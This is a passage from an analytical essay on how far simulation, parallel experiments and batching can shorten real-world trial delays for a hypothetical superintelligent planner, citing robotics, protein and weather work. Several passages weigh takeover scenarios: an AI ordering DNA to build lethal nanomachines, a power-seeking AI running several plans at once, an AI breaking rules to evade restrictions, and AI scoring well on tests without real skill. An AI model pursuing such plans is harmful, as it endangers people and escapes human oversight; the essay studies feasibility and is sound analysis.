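The same article describes how much real data a good simulator can require. By 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The simulated miles outnumbered the real ones by a thousand to one, but Waymo needed the real miles to make the simulator realistic. The article also cites Waymo's avoidance of freeways as a sign of how little simulation had achieved, but that example is out of date because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

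### How a search finds the simulator's mistakes

The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a plan performs in a model of the world and how it performs in the world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls this the performance gap and distinguishes it from the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the world. A simulator can be wrong about many things without creating a simulation gap, as long as the plan doesn't depend on those things.

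Plans found by searching in a simulator tend to depend on the things the simulator gets wrong. Suppose a planner simulates 1,000 plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the simulator adds random error with the same standard deviation. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of the 1,000 will typically score about 46 points above average. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so on average half of that lead does too, and the chosen plan will be only about 23 points above average in the real world.

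Searching a million plans raises the best simulated score to about 69 points above average and the real result to about 34. The longer search still finds a better plan, but the simulated score now exceeds the real result by 34 points, up from 23.

Simulator bugs do more damage than random errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 works only because of a bug, scoring 100 points above average in the simulator and failing in the world. A search of ten plans will almost certainly not include such a plan. A search of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and if it does, it will choose one. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that robots trained in simulation can do very well there by exploiting such errors. A planner with unlimited time to think would search more plans than any other, so it would have to be especially careful about trusting the highest-scoring plan.

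### Robots trained in simulation

Robotics provides the most direct measurements of the simulation gap, because researchers can run the same control program in simulation and on a real robot. They usually narrow the gap with *domain randomization*, training the robot in thousands of simulated worlds that differ at random. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. A robot that has learned to lift simulated cups ranging from slippery to sticky doesn't need a measurement of the real cup's friction.

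Randomization covers only what the simulator contains. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) points out that randomization varies a fixed list of quantities but leaves the simulator's formulas for their effects unchanged. Aljalbout and colleagues note, for example, that simulators rarely model batteries. If a simulator leaves them out, varying friction will not prepare a robot for motors that weaken as the voltage drops.

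*SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to take over a retractor, the tool that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The arm grasped the retractor in 94 percent of simulated trials and 90 percent of 50 real trials on a dummy abdomen. In 78 percent of the real trials, it also kept the wound open as the surgeon had set it.

The team then removed features of the system one at a time. Removing the mask that hides everything in the camera image except the instrument lowered the success rate only to 88 percent in simulation, but to 22 percent in reality. Of the eight versions in the main comparison, the one without the mask ranked third in simulation but last in real trials. A designer who chose features by their simulated scores might well have dropped the mask, even though it mattered most in real trials.

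*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose language model trained in simulation to control robot arms. At each step, the model looks at camera images, reasons in text and gives the next position for the gripper. Its only reward in training was based on whether the simulator reported success. The researchers then tested it on a real two-armed robot it had never encountered, asking it to pick up objects and push blocks into a row. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the same model without the training succeeded in none. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent.

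Both teams designed their systems so that some of the simulator's errors would not matter. Wang and colleagues hid the background because they could not simulate it realistically for every operating room. Tang and colleagues left motor control to each robot's ordinary software, so their model never had to learn how a simulated motor behaves. This is the same strategy as choosing plans that depend only on the predictable parts of the world.

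Results elsewhere vary widely. In the best recent case, *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026), a robot trained in simulation succeeded in 390 of 400 real attempts to position an ultrasound probe. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five programs succeeded in an average of 25 percent of real attempts across four household tasks, ranging from 40 percent for putting a banana on a plate to 10 percent for hanging a mug on a rack. But the programs and tasks that did worst in reality had also done worst in simulation, so much of that failure came from a lack of skill that was already evident in simulation.

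A robot trained in simulation can also have a low success rate and still do better than one trained on a few real demonstrations. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a robot that learned from about 800 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded only 35 percent of the time. Robots that learned from 10 or 50 real ones did worse, although they used a different kind of model. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares the two sources of data more evenly, using a humanoid robot. With 100 demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded 46.7 percent of the time if they were real and 43.3 percent if they were simulated. Simulated demonstrations were much easier to add, and with 800 of them per task the robot succeeded 66.7 percent of the time.

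A simulator's errors matter more in competition. Sony AI trained its table tennis robot, Ace, in simulation because real-world training would have been slow, expensive and dangerous. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (2026) explains that a human opponent can exploit any difference between the simulated ball and a real one. Sony's engineers therefore had to model effects such as the ball buckling as it hits the table. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace beat elite players in April 2025 but could not outplay professionals. A year later it had beaten seven ranked professionals, and each of those matches was also a real trial that could reveal where the simulator was wrong.

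### Molecules and materials

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can predict the folded structures of many proteins from their sequences in minutes or hours, whereas determining a structure in the laboratory can take months or years. It avoids calculating the forces on every atom by using what it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, so its speed depends on those earlier experiments.

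AlphaFold's predictions still need checking where details matter. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses*, compared them with experimental data and found that about 10 percent of the parts AlphaFold was most confident about had errors large enough to mislead somebody designing a drug. To build a machine out of proteins, a designer would have to predict not only their folded shapes but also how they move, react and stick to one another.

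titotal, the computational physicist who criticised the webcam claim, argues that even knowing all the relevant laws of physics doesn't make such predictions possible. The behaviour of electrons in a material follows from the Schrödinger equation, but each electron affects every other one, so the calculation has to cover all their positions together. With a coarse grid of 10 points in each of three dimensions, describing 28 electrons takes 10^(3 × 28) = 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

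Physicists therefore use approximations, and titotal compares two of them on the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED, for example. The method that needs less computing is often off by a factor of two or more. The more accurate method, GW, was off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide.

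| Electrons | Cheaper method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These are titotal's illustrative times for a 128-core supercomputer. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for the faster method, and with the fourth power for GW. A computer a thousand times faster would let GW handle only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time. titotal adds that a block of real silicon contains impurities, so even a perfect solution for pure silicon would not give the real block's exact properties.

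titotal then applies this to a scenario of Yudkowsky's that resembles the one Kelly attacked. An AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, and somebody mixes the resulting proteins into a tiny factory that builds deadly nanomachines. titotal puts the chance that at least one step is impossible to compute in practice, and so needs real experiments, above 99 percent. This is a guess, and some of the steps are far from titotal's own field. It also applies to one exotic plan, and titotal doesn't claim that every route to power is so hard to compute.

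The band gap example is good evidence that knowing the laws is not enough, but it's weaker evidence about what a future AI could calculate. titotal's accuracy figures date from 2006. titotal writes that machine learning has mostly sped up existing approximations without making them more accurate, because it learns from their results. But titotal adds that efforts to find better approximations could improve accuracy, and one has since done so for some problems. In *Accurate and Scalable Exchange-Correlation with Deep Learning* (2025), a team at Microsoft trained a model on results from calculations that are much more accurate but take far more computing power. The model predicted the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms to within the usual standard for chemical accuracy, though small molecules are much simpler than a protein factory.

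A planner also seldom needs accuracy to within 1 percent. titotal describes how materials scientists use rough simulations to discard most of their candidates and then make only the most promising ones. Suppose one material in 1,000 has the right properties, and a simulation passes it along with 1 percent of the others. The laboratory still has to make and test about 11 materials, but at one a week that takes 11 weeks, while testing all 1,000 would take 19 years.

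### Why better measurements add so little to a weather forecast

In some systems, a planner can know the rules, have plenty of computing power and still fail to predict the result. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so every error in measuring it grows too. If errors double every T days, measuring the starting state k times more precisely extends the forecast by

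extra days = T × log₂(k)

If errors double every two days, making measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold improvement offsets about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). A millionfold improvement would extend it by about 40 days, and extending it by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise.

Even this formula is too optimistic for weather, where very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) puts the limit of useful daily forecasts at about 10 days and finds that starting errors ten times smaller would add up to five more days, compared with the 6.6 the formula gives. Perfect knowledge of the atmosphere's physics would not remove this limit.

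Chaos matters less when a planner can revise the plan as new information arrives. A ship's captain doesn't need to know in March what the wind will be on 1 June, because a new forecast arrives every day and the ship can change course. Many averages are also predictable even in chaotic systems. For example, forecasters can easily predict that July in Stockholm will be warmer than January. Chaos limits a plan only if the planner has to commit early to something that depends on unpredictable details, such as launching a fleet on a date fixed months ahead.

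### Simulated people

A planner that wants to know how people will react can ask a language model to simulate them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to answer questions as each person. The participants took a standard survey of social attitudes twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. The model matched their answers 85 percent as well as they matched their own. A model given only their demographic details reached 71 percent, which means that much of the accuracy required little knowledge of the individual.

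Simulated people have done much worse on newer and more varied questions. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies on real Americans and on simulated copies built from extensive data about each person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the copy's averaged about 0.2, so the copies accounted for about 4 percent of the differences between people. The detailed personal data also did little to improve predictions of the group's average answer.

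Simulated survey respondents can produce accurate averages and still be seriously wrong in other ways. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate political and social groups while playing respondents from a major American election survey. Its average ratings were close to the real ones, but its answers varied too little. Nearly half of the relationships between personal traits and opinions differed significantly from those in the real data, and about a third of these were in the wrong direction. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later.

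Games of strategy are closer to what a planner would face in a market. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets 20 dollars extra. The best request depends on how far ahead the other player thinks, and most people ask for 17, 18 or 19. Almost none of the models and methods they tried reproduced the pattern of human choices.

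These results fit the forecasting studies in the previous section, where Vivalt found that newer models predicted the average effects of economic trials about as accurately as a small real trial would. Language models seem to be better at predicting how a group will respond on average than at simulating particular people. Predicting the average may be enough for an online shop choosing between two web pages, but it's much less useful to a planner that has to persuade one judge or outbid one rival.

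Markets are also hard to simulate because people react to one another. If simulated buyers are slightly too willing to follow a trend, each one pushes the next a little further, and a small error about individuals can become a large error about the price. The planner could correct this by comparing the simulation with real buyers, but it would have to wait for them to buy.

### Learning to plan from practice

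Simulation can also train the planner itself. This matters most for long plans, because a planner that learns only from year-long projects waits a year for each project's result. In simulation it could finish thousands of projects in a day and learn general skills, such as when to check an assumption or drop a failing approach.

Simulated trials can work well in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in about nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself. If each game had taken an hour, playing them one after another would have taken about 5,000 years.

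Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through repeated practice, but this took AlphaZero a few hours and the cars more than two decades. The AI Futures Project argues that the cars improved slowly because of poor data efficiency, not safety. Either way, a learner can get a given amount of practice much sooner in a simulated game than on the road.

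Narayanan and Kapoor also describe limits on speed that don't depend on safety. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' habits, so an AI may have to learn on the job in each industry or even each firm. Privacy rules may stop it from pooling what it learns. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to restrict. An AI willing to break rules could escape some of these restrictions, but it would still have to learn how a particular firm works.

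Tom Reed takes this argument further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that an AI can't get good at most tasks without practising them, and that most of the data needed for practice don't exist yet. The internet contains a lot of working code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of investment in a young company). An AI that learns more from each example would still have no examples of such work to learn from. Reed compares relying on descriptions and advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

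Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace real trials. The first is that an AI confined to a data centre has to judge its progress by tests, and it can improve its scores without getting better at the real task. He cites a finding that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass a popular coding benchmark's automatic grading. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that buyers reveal what they want only when they choose what to buy. Until a product is on sale, that information doesn't exist, so even a perfect simulator would lack it.

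Reed's argument is persuasive about markets but too strong about data in general. Court records, company accounts and histories describe what people did and how it turned out, as well as what they advised. Language models can forecast the results of some experiments on people without having run any, which would be hard to explain if they had learned nothing about outcomes from descriptions. His conclusion is also mainly about how AI systems become capable. If he is right, much of the waiting would come before an AI could carry out an ambitious plan, while companies put it to work throughout the economy. An AI that had already learned from that work would face fewer delays later.

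Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, had made the opposing case to Narayanan a year earlier. In their conversation, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), she suggested that skill may transfer from areas where practice is easy, such as games, code and AI companies' own internal work. For instance, after 10 million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million.

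Cotra's hypothetical numbers illustrate how much depends on whether skills learned in simulation transfer to real jobs. If 1,000 copies of an AI each attempted one month-long task at a time, ten million attempts would take more than 800 years, while 10,000 would take ten months. She thinks the missing skills may be few and general, mainly noticing one's own errors and learning from little data. An AI that acquired those skills in simulation might not need long practice in each new job.

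### What would count against Narayanan

Narayanan told Cotra that truly convincing simulations, or substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks, would change his mind about the speed limit. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop any real-world ability wholly or mostly in a laboratory, and gave driving, planning a wedding and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client as examples. He also said it would be "a big shift" if a general-purpose assistant arrived in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it.

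As of late 2026, the robots meet part of this test. Ace learned to beat professionals largely in simulation, and Tang and colleagues' model learned to use a real robot without any real robot data. Training that model on three sets of simulated tasks also raised its success rate on a fourth, longer set, which it had not practised, from 0.4 to 39 percent. Tang and colleagues also report that agents built on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, have outperformed the best earlier robot programs on two benchmarks. They suggest that Astra's training in using computers may be one reason. That would be the kind of transfer Cotra described, but outsiders can't confirm it because AI companies don't publish enough about their training data.

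Robots are a favourable case, though, because their physics is largely known and a robot can detect within seconds whether it has picked up the cup. Weddings and legal complaints depend on what other people want, and nobody has built a good simulator of that. Training software agents on simulated mishaps may help a little. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) adapts domain randomization to agents that use software tools, introducing garbled text, failed connections and irrelevant tools instead of varying friction. This helps prepare an agent for unreliable websites, but not for customers who don't want to cooperate.

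Andon Labs has had AI agents run both simulated and real businesses, which allows a rough comparison of long-term planning in the two settings. In its *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), an AI runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500. Mona, the Gemini-based agent that runs the company's real café in Stockholm, still had not made a profit after nearly seven months. A café is harder to run than a vending machine, and one café could fail under any manager, so these results don't measure the gap between simulation and reality exactly. But they do show that success in the simulated business was not enough to predict success in the real one.

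The best-known measure of long tasks provides little information about this kind of work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This reached at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, up from about one hour for a model released early in 2025. But according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks also involve software, where an agent can run its code and see the real result almost at once. The tasks involve very little waiting on other people, which makes up most of a months-long plan.

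## Running many trials at once

When a planner can't predict or simulate a result, it has to run a real trial and wait. But it can run many trials during the same wait. For example, a hundred copies of an AI could start a hundred experiments on the same morning. This shortens the total wait only if the planner can design each trial without knowing the results of the others.

### One contaminated bottle in 1,024

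Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 bottles of a chemical and knows that exactly one is contaminated. A test takes 60 days and can detect the contamination in a mixture of drops from many bottles. The laboratory could mix drops from half the bottles, wait for the result, and then repeat the test on half of whichever group contains the contaminated bottle. Since 2^10 = 1,024, this takes ten tests, one after another, or 600 days.

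The laboratory could also run ten tests together and finish in 60 days. It numbers the bottles from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. One test mixes drops from every bottle whose first digit is 1, another from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. A positive test means the contaminated bottle has a 1 in that position, so the ten results together give its number. No test depends on the result of another, so the laboratory can run them all at once and avoid nine waits without adding any tests.

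The method relies on knowing that only one bottle is bad. If bottles 1 and 2 were both contaminated, the tests would give the same results as if bottle 3, which is clean, were the bad one. Unreliable tests are easier to deal with. If each test is wrong 1 percent of the time, all ten will be right about 90 percent of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises that to 99.7 percent, and all the tests can still run in one round.

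### A procedure with six steps

Suppose the laboratory is developing a six-step procedure for making a drug. Each step has ten possible settings, only one of which works, and a wrong setting ruins everything after it, so the laboratory can judge a step only if all the earlier steps are right. If it tests one step per round, trying all ten settings at once, it needs 60 trials over six rounds. To finish in three rounds, it has to test two steps per round by trying all 100 combinations of their settings, which takes 300 trials in total.

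| Steps settled per round | Rounds | Trials | Total wait at 60 days per round | Cost at $100 per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60 | 360 days | $6,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 300 | 180 days | $30,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 120 days | $200,000 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 60 days | $100 million |

Going from six rounds to three takes 240 extra trials, which many laboratories could afford. Going from two rounds to one takes 998,000.

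Better inference greatly reduces the number of trials this requires. If the planner can rule out eight of the ten settings for each step in advance, only 2^6 = 64 combinations remain, and it can try them all in one round. The less knowledgeable planner needed about as many trials, but spread over six rounds. A superhuman AI might therefore get more out of a large laboratory than human scientists would.

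The laboratory could also test each step without waiting for the previous one to succeed. If it can buy the correct product of each step from a supplier, it can test all six steps separately in one round, with only 60 trials. Engineers similarly test a rocket engine on a stand before the rest of the rocket exists.

### When a few batches are enough

Choosing between two existing treatments is more like the problem with the bottles, because doctors can test both from the start. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) examines how much is lost when doctors can look at the results only a few times. Statisticians call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, because a player has to find out which machine pays best while spending money on them. The regret here is the total benefit lost by giving some patients the worse treatment.

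One method splits each batch of patients evenly between two treatments and then runs a statistical test. If one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. If neither is clearly better before the last batch, the doctors choose the treatment with the better average result so far.

With T patients and constant adjustment, the worst-case regret grows as the square root of T. With M batches it grows as

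T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives 10,000 for one batch, 464 for two, 193 for three and 136 for four, compared with 100 for adjusting after every patient. If each result takes 60 days, adjusting that often would take more than 1,600 years, while three batches would take six months.

The batches have to be the right size. With three batches, the formula puts the first check after about 190 patients and the second after about 2,700. If the three batches were equal, nearly 1,700 people would get the worse treatment before anyone looked at the results, compared with about 95 under the formula.

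*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends this to any fixed number of options. The number of batches needed to keep the worst-case regret near its minimum grows as log log T, so squaring the number of patients adds only about one batch. In simulations with three options and 50,000 trials, four batches did nearly as well as adjusting after every trial. The paper also proves that choosing batch sizes along the way hardly improves on fixing them in advance. When one option is clearly better than the rest, much smaller losses are possible, but a planner needs more batches to achieve them, roughly in proportion to log T.

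These results assume that the odds for each option stay fixed, that one trial doesn't affect another, and that the planner knows the total number of trials in advance. They also assume that every option is available from the start. If chemists can design a drug only after seeing why the first one failed, that drug isn't among the initial options, so the planner can't find it by changing the batch sizes.

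### When parallel queries barely help

Optimisation theory studies a problem closely related to the six-step procedure, in which a planner adjusts d settings to find the lowest point on a bowl-shaped surface with sharp creases. Each query returns the height and slope at one point. In the standard method, gradient descent, the planner takes a step downhill, measures again and repeats. In the 1990s the mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski asked whether a planner could finish in far fewer rounds by querying many points at once.

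Nemirovski constructed a surface that depends on a series of hidden directions, nearly all of which the planner has to learn to get close to the bottom. When there are many settings, any point chosen without knowing a hidden direction is almost certain to lie at nearly a right angle to it, so the direction has almost no effect on the height there. Nemirovski also added small offsets that put the directions in order, so that the next one to be found always masks those after it. A whole batch of queries can then reveal only one new direction, just as a thousand trials of the drug procedure's third step would be useless before the laboratory had settled the second.

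Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019) strengthened this result in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*. Gradient descent needs about 1/ε² rounds to get within ε of the lowest height. They proved that no method can do much better until the number of rounds reaches about √d, even if the number of queries per round is any fixed power of d. For a million settings, √d is 1,000, but this leaves out some large factors. With a million queries per round, the theorem's exact conditions guarantee only seven or eight rounds.

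Parallel queries do help when the planner needs more accuracy. It can sample many points around its current position, build a smoothed picture of the surface nearby, and take better steps. With a million settings and an ε of 0.0001, the best method that makes one query at a time needs about a million rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors. The method Bubeck and colleagues propose needs about 46,000 rounds but makes roughly 5 × 10^18 queries in total.

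Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, found similar limits for smooth surfaces and for many other versions of the problem. A planner needs nearly as many rounds as it would without parallel queries, unless the number of queries per round grows exponentially with the number of settings. With that many queries, it could measure points all over the surface, as in trying all million combinations in the drug example.

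These are worst cases that mathematicians designed to be hard. In a real recipe, a few ingredients may matter much more than the rest, and some may act independently. Diakonikolas and Guzmán note that many classical computing problems take very few rounds with enough processors. The theorems show that a planner can't always make up for fewer rounds by running more trials in each, but they don't show how often this will be a problem in practice.

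### An automated laboratory in Boston

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have used an AI to run many physical trials at once. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a fluorescent test protein. The protein was made by cell-free synthesis, which uses DNA and the extracted contents of cells instead of living cells. Each plastic plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.

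| Round | Mixtures tested | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from |
| 2 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, the paper describing the previous record, better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 7,809 | A different way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

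Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, about 1,500 more than the sum of the individual rounds, and 36,000 for the whole project. The cost fell from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422, and the yield rose by 27 percent.

The project took six months, although the mixtures usually needed only 20 hours to react, so six reactions in series would take five days. Most of the remaining time probably went on preparing and running the plates, buying ingredients and improving the process. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and made the better cell extract. They also changed several chemical solutions after the first round because copies of the same mixture were giving very different results. One solution kept forming solid particles, a problem that running more trials would not have fixed.

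According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 set the record within three rounds and two months of getting the software and papers. But the better DNA and cell extract arrived at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Nobody ran the same project with smaller batches, so it's also unclear how many rounds the large ones saved. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred parallel hypotheses, rather than to superior intelligence. That explanation is plausible, but Ginkgo has a commercial interest in it because it sells this kind of laboratory.

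The trials were cheap enough to run by the thousand because each used only 20 microlitres of liquid, less than a drop, but small trials can mislead. The mixture that made protein most cheaply in 2-millilitre tubes yielded about 3 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the small wells, the lowest yield in the wells among the six best mixtures. One likely reason is that less oxygen reaches the liquid in the wells. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests running many rough tests together. This reduces random error, since averaging 16 copies of a test cuts the typical error to a quarter, but it doesn't correct an error that all 16 wells share, such as one caused by a lack of oxygen.

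### Other automated campaigns

Lila Sciences, a company that builds automated laboratories, claims to have saved even more time. According to IBM's *The scientific sprint*, Lila's platform took four months to find new catalysts for making hydrogen, with a new composition about every two weeks, whereas experts had expected conventional research to take ten years. If each new composition came from a new round, the platform ran eight or nine rounds. The figures come from the company, and experts' guesses about how long conventional research would have taken are a weak basis for comparison.

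*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes AI agents that searched for molecules by running chemistry calculations instead of physical experiments. The agents attempted 44 trials, two at a time, and 39 succeeded. A human operator sent 24 messages during the session. A typical successful trial took 6.5 minutes. The calculations took 7.1 hours in total, so running them in pairs could have cut the time to about 3.6 hours, but the search took 6 hours and 15 minutes. One possible reason is that the agents had to wait for the slower calculation in each pair to finish.

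Waiting for every trial to finish usually takes longer in a larger batch. If a planner filed 20 unrelated lawsuits at once, the chance that all of them closed within the median time for such cases would be about one in a million. The planner could act on the first few results instead, as long as the quick cases were a good guide to the slow ones.

### Limits on parallel trials

Running trials in parallel does not shorten any single trial. A two-year cancer test on a thousand rats still takes two years. Moderna's vaccine trial ran at about 100 sites at once, but that did not shorten the 28 days between doses.

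A large batch of trials also produces more false positives. If a planner tests 1,000 useless ideas and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false positive on each, about 50 will appear to work. The planner can demand stronger evidence, which requires more data, or retest the ideas that appeared to work, which adds a round. For the drug procedure, a planner that ran a million trials at once might still have to wait for a second round to confirm the results.

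Sometimes trials have to share the same subjects. With ten customers a day, the Stockholm café would need almost four months to test one new greeting. Testing five new greetings one after another would take about 19 months. Testing them all at once would take about 11 and a half months, because the tests can share one group of customers who hear the old greeting. That saving is useful but much smaller than the fivefold gain the café would get from having five times as many customers.

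Trials in one market can also interfere with one another. Suppose a website rents out 100 rooms and gets 2,000 visitors. At the normal price, 5 percent of them book, which fills every room. The website then tests a discount on half the visitors, and 8 percent of that half want to book. That leaves 80 people in the discount group and 50 in the other group wanting the same 100 rooms. If the rooms go to whoever arrives first, the discount group will get about 62 and the other group about 38. The discount appears to raise bookings by 60 percent, but offering it to everyone would still fill only 100 rooms, at a lower price.

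The website could avoid this by offering the discount in some cities and not in others, but then it could run only as many trials as it has separate cities. It could also switch the whole market between the two prices from week to week, but then it would have to wait weeks for a result. Traders testing a hundred strategies at once have a similar problem, because strategies that buy the same share would push up its price for one another.

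An AI can't run trials in parallel on a target that exists only once. An AI opening cafés in Sweden could try different applications in many of the country's 290 municipalities at the same time, but it couldn't have the one parliament vote on a hundred versions of a bill and then keep the most successful. A litigant can bring similar cases in several lower courts to learn which arguments judges accept, but a country's court of last resort usually decides the question once, and the lower courts then follow its ruling. A planner can prepare for such a decision with polls, private conversations and similar cases elsewhere, but these substitutes help only to the extent that their results match how the real target behaves. A failed attempt on the real target may also change how it responds to the next one.

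Cost grows at least in proportion to the number of trials. Smith and colleagues found that chemicals and disposable supplies, not staff, made up most of the cost of their automated laboratory, so automation may make extra trials much cheaper but not free. A planner can buy thousands of tiny chemical reactions, but few could afford to build ten chip factories to compare their designs. More trials also give other people more chances to notice what the planner is doing.

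### How much of biology can run in parallel

Amodei's estimate for biology depends partly on his view that "many, perhaps most" of the major discoveries are independent of one another. He bases this view partly on his experience as a biologist, and he expects that hundreds of such discoveries could be made if someone made the right connections.

Some discoveries on his list did depend on others. Biologists worked out that CRISPR was part of an immune system by matching pieces of bacterial DNA with viral DNA, which they could do only because genome sequencing had filled databases with both. Optogenetics, which makes nerve cells respond to light, relied on a gene from algae and on methods for putting genes into nerve cells. But these examples don't count against his point about the near future, because sequencing and gene transfer already exist and researchers could start today on many projects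 that need them.

Even if most discoveries are independent, the few that aren't may determine how long the programme takes. Suppose a century of progress consists of 100 major discoveries that take two years each. With enough teams, all 100 would take two years if none depended on another. If the longest chain contains four discoveries, each of which needs the one before, the programme takes eight years, which fits Amodei's estimate. A chain of eight would take sixteen years, even if the other 92 discoveries were independent. Amodei's estimate is sensitive to the length of the longest chain, which is a guess.

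Independence also helps a field more than it helps a particular plan. Medicine advances whichever diseases researchers cure first, while a plan that needs one specific drug has to wait for every step leading to it. An AI seeking power could get around this by pursuing several plans at once. If six independent plans each had a 30 percent chance of working, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one worked. But the plans would probably share some weaknesses, such as needing the same computers or the same people's cooperation, which would make them more likely to all fail together.

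### Building for several possible answers

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also suggests skipping the test by building for all of the planner's ten best guesses. Its example is the GPS satellites, which had two clock settings. Engineers let the clock on an early satellite run uncorrected for about 20 days, measured how fast it ran, and then switched on the correction. Because they had provided both settings, they didn't need the answer before launch, and a wrong guess would not have ruined the satellite. But they still had to wait for a measurement to know which setting to use.

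The United States took a similar approach to COVID-19 in 2020, backing six vaccines from different developers instead of waiting to see whether the first one worked. One, from Sanofi and GSK, produced too weak an immune response in older people and fell months behind, but by then two others were nearly ready. Backing several made it less likely that the country would need another round of development, though each vaccine still needed its own trial.

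Building for ten possible answers works well when there is only one unknown and the right answer is among the ten. Suppose a plan has six unknowns, and for each one the planner's ten best guesses include the right answer 95 percent of the time. If the unknowns are independent, the guesses will cover all six right answers about 74 percent of the time. If the planner can prepare for each unknown separately, it needs 60 alternatives. But if every combination requires a different design, it needs a million, as many as the laboratory needed to settle its six-step procedure in one round.

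## Using faster channels and shortening the delays

Running trials in parallel makes better use of a wait but doesn't shorten it. A planner that can't wait that long can work in a *fast channel*, a field such as software where results return in seconds to hours. It can also judge a slow project by an early sign of how it will turn out, or try to speed up the slow process itself.

### Translating Bun in eleven days

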